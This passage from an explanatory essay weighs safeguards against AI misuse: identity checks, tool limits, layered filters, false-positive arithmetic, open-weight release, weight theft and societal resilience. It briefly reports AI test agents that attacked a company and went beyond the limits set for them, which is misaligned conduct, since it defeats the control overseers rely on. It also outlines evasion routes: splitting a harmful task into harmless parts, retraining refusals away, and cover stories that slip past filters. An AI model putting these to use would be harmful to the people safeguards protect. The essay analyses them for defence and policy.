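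A provider can instead check who is asking. It might give a hospital laboratory or a security company answers that it withholds from the public. This discourages anonymous misuse and restores the vaccine researcher's access. But honest users give up some privacy, and students, hobbyists and the volunteers who maintain some of the world's most important software may have no institution to vouch for them. Identity checks also don't stop a qualified person with bad intentions. The 2023 order included plans for similar checks on the names, addresses and means of payment of foreigners who rented American computing power through foreign resellers.

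Providers or users can limit an agent's tools and permissions. An agent that cannot make payments can't be tricked into making one, whatever instructions it receives, so this is perhaps the most dependable safeguard. It is also the one that most obviously makes an agent less useful, because an agent without payment tools can't pay a user's electricity bill. Asking a person to approve risky actions keeps the agent more useful, but people tend to trust automated systems more than they should.

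Developers combine these layers, hoping one will catch what another misses. If each of five layers stops 80% of harmful attempts and their failures are independent, only 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, of attempts get through. If all five fail on the same attempts, 20% get through, the same as with one layer. Real systems are somewhere in between. For example, the intruders who posed as a security firm in 2025 used a story that could get past both a model trained to help with legitimate testing and a filter looking for suspicious requests.

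### Why nearly every flag is wrong

Screening is also difficult because malicious requests are rare, a problem that better software only partly solves. Suppose 10 requests in every million are malicious, and a filter catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In every million requests, it catches 9.9 malicious ones on average and flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 1,000 flagged requests is malicious.

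In general, the chance that a flagged request is malicious is

P = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where b is the share of requests that are malicious, s is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. Raising s from 99% to 100% changes almost nothing. Reducing f helps a great deal.

| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | Wrong flags per million requests | Share of flags that are right |
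|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1 in 2 |

Even the filter in the top row is useful, since a flagged request is about 100 times as likely to be malicious as an average one. But a service with 100 million requests a day would get a million flags, too many for people to check. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 4,000 people working eight-hour shifts. So software has to make most of the decisions, and the provider has to decide how many honest users it is willing to block. Refusing 1,000 harmless questions to stop one prohibited request seems worthwhile if that request could help somebody build a weapon, but absurd if it is for a rude poem.

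A second, more thorough filter can check only the requests that the first one flagged. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent, about 100 wrong flags per million requests would remain, and one flag in 11 would be right. In practice the two filters will often make the same mistakes. For example, both are likely to flag a harmless question about growing a virus.

Providers can also look for repeated flags across a whole account. Wrong flags are concentrated among certain users. A virologist who asks about viruses all day may be flagged every day, while someone who uses the model for recipes never is. If wrong flags were spread evenly, a harmless user who made 20 requests would have only about a 0.1% chance of getting three or more. Because they aren't, monitoring accounts shifts the burden from all users to a few professionals, often those who could do the most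 good with the model, which is a strong argument for combining it with identity checks.

### A harmful task in harmless parts

All of these measures depend on malicious requests looking different from harmless ones, which they may not. A person can divide a harmful task into parts that are harmful only in combination, just as someone planning a burglary can buy a ladder, a torch and a street map from three different shops without giving any of the shopkeepers a reason to be suspicious.

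Bengio and colleagues list this among the known ways around safeguards. The filter's accuracy on single requests hardly matters, because the filter would be correct to pass each one. A provider that examines the whole conversation is more likely to recognise the plan, but the parts may be spread over several conversations, or over several companies that don't share their records. If the companies did share them, they would also learn much more about all their honest customers.

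A person who hands an agent an entire job has to reveal more of their intent than one who asks separate questions. But an agent can also make intent harder to detect, because it may make hundreds of tool calls, nearly all of them routine, and the owner of each tool sees only the calls to that tool. In cybersecurity, a monitor may be able to tell defenders from intruders only by what they do with the results.

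### Weights that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards depend on the provider running the model. Users can run an open-weight model on their own computers, where the provider can't screen requests, check identities or close accounts.

Developers still have good reasons to release weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which most universities and many countries can't afford. With the weights, others can adapt the model to a neglected language or to legal and medical work, and a hospital can use it without sending patients' records to another company. More researchers can also look for flaws. Nobody can take the model away once it is released, which matters to foreign customers who lost access to two of Anthropic's models in 2026 because of a US order.

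Safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models. A user can delete the filtering software or train the model a little further to undo its refusals. Removing hazardous material from the data before training gives longer-lasting protection. Bengio and colleagues report that it can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added afterwards, though it may also weaken useful abilities. Before OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, it tried to estimate the danger by retraining them for harmful purposes, and reported that they did not reach its high-capability thresholds. This is a better test than checking whether the original model refuses, but it can show only what OpenAI's own retraining achieved.

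A release also can't be undone. A hosting site can delete its copy, which stops many casual users, but not the copies people have already made. If somebody discovers a dangerous ability a year later, the developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Releasing in stages, first to auditors and then to larger groups, is therefore favoured, because a developer may never be able to repair a premature release, whereas waiting six months loses six months of benefits.

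In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. If open models follow METR's trend since 2023 with a one-year lag, they can complete tasks about a seventh as long as the leading models can. With that lag, any ability a company restricts today may be freely available in about a year, which for Mythos Preview would be around April 2027. This estimate is rough, because the lag comes from general benchmarks and could be longer or shorter for hacking.

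The 2023 order had asked for advice on open weights. In 2024 NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, concluded that there was too little evidence to justify restricting them, but advised the government to gather more and keep the option open. It considered marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to the danger from models and other technology that people already have. This is the right comparison for a single release, but it can mislead when there are many. If each of ten releases adds 5% to the existing risk, the total rises by 63%, even though no one developer seems to have done much harm.

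Keeping weights secret limits misuse only if nobody steals them. As of December 2025, no theft of a model's weights had been publicly confirmed, but Bengio and colleagues doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. A thief could remove the safeguards just as the user of an open-weight model can, and the stolen model would probably be stronger than open-weight ones.

### Rival remedies

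Some researchers would prefer that nobody built the most autonomous agents. Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow with the control that people give up, partly because an agent's errors compound. An attacker who hijacks an agent can also use the private data it sends out to find more victims. Mitchell and colleagues do not oppose all agents, and they think systems that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefits and risks. All four worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's test agents attacked the following year. Those agents come close to the four researchers' definition of full autonomy, since they went beyond the limits set for them.

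This remedy would do more to prevent accidents than misuse. The system used in the 2025 espionage campaign was only partly autonomous, yet it did most of the work of breaking in. Criminals would also ignore a rule against full autonomy. Supporters can reply that most criminals use what reputable companies build, so limits on what those companies build would still matter. But partial and full autonomy are hard to tell apart when ordinary programming agents already write and run their own code. The remedy's effect depends almost entirely on how tight the "predefined constraints" are and whether anyone is actually monitoring the agent.

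A developer can restrict who uses its strongest models without changing the models themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* argues that such strategies become less feasible as more developers can build advanced systems, and that they prevent good uses along with bad ones. The paper dates from 2024, before open models had closed most of the gap with closed ones. Restrictions also favour those already granted access, which may include a large bank but not the volunteer who maintains software the bank depends on.

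These objections show that restrictions are temporary, but temporary restrictions can still help. The PHP repair took 71 days from the first report, so even a six-month head start would allow time for similar repairs. It would not help servers whose owners never install them. A restriction's value therefore depends on what defenders do before it stops working.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they put more weight on defences outside the model. They want a broad set of these, and call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected part. Bengio and colleagues give examples such as companies screening orders for synthetic DNA, hospitals keeping offline backups, and vaccine stockpiles. These measures work whichever model an attacker used, and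 many would help even if the attacker used none. They also block few legitimate uses of AI, although a biologist may have to wait while a DNA company checks an order.

Bengio and colleagues found little research so far on how well resilience measures work against harms from AI. Industry-linked initiatives had promised tens of millions of dollars for resilience, compared with the hundreds of billions that companies had announced for data centres. Governments have begun to spend more. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain's latest budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI and for cyber defences, including protection for schools and hospitals, and a bill before Parliament would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

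Kapoor and colleagues also believe that organisations change more slowly than AI does. This is a problem for their own remedy, resilience, because it depends on the same owners who take years to install a free patch. Slow change may also delay harmful uses, but a small group of attackers needs fewer approvals than a health service does. Some harms also allow no full recovery. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, but a pandemic would kill many people even in a country with good stockpiles. For such harms, it is probably worth blocking more legitimate work to keep the strongest AI help out of reach for a few extra months.
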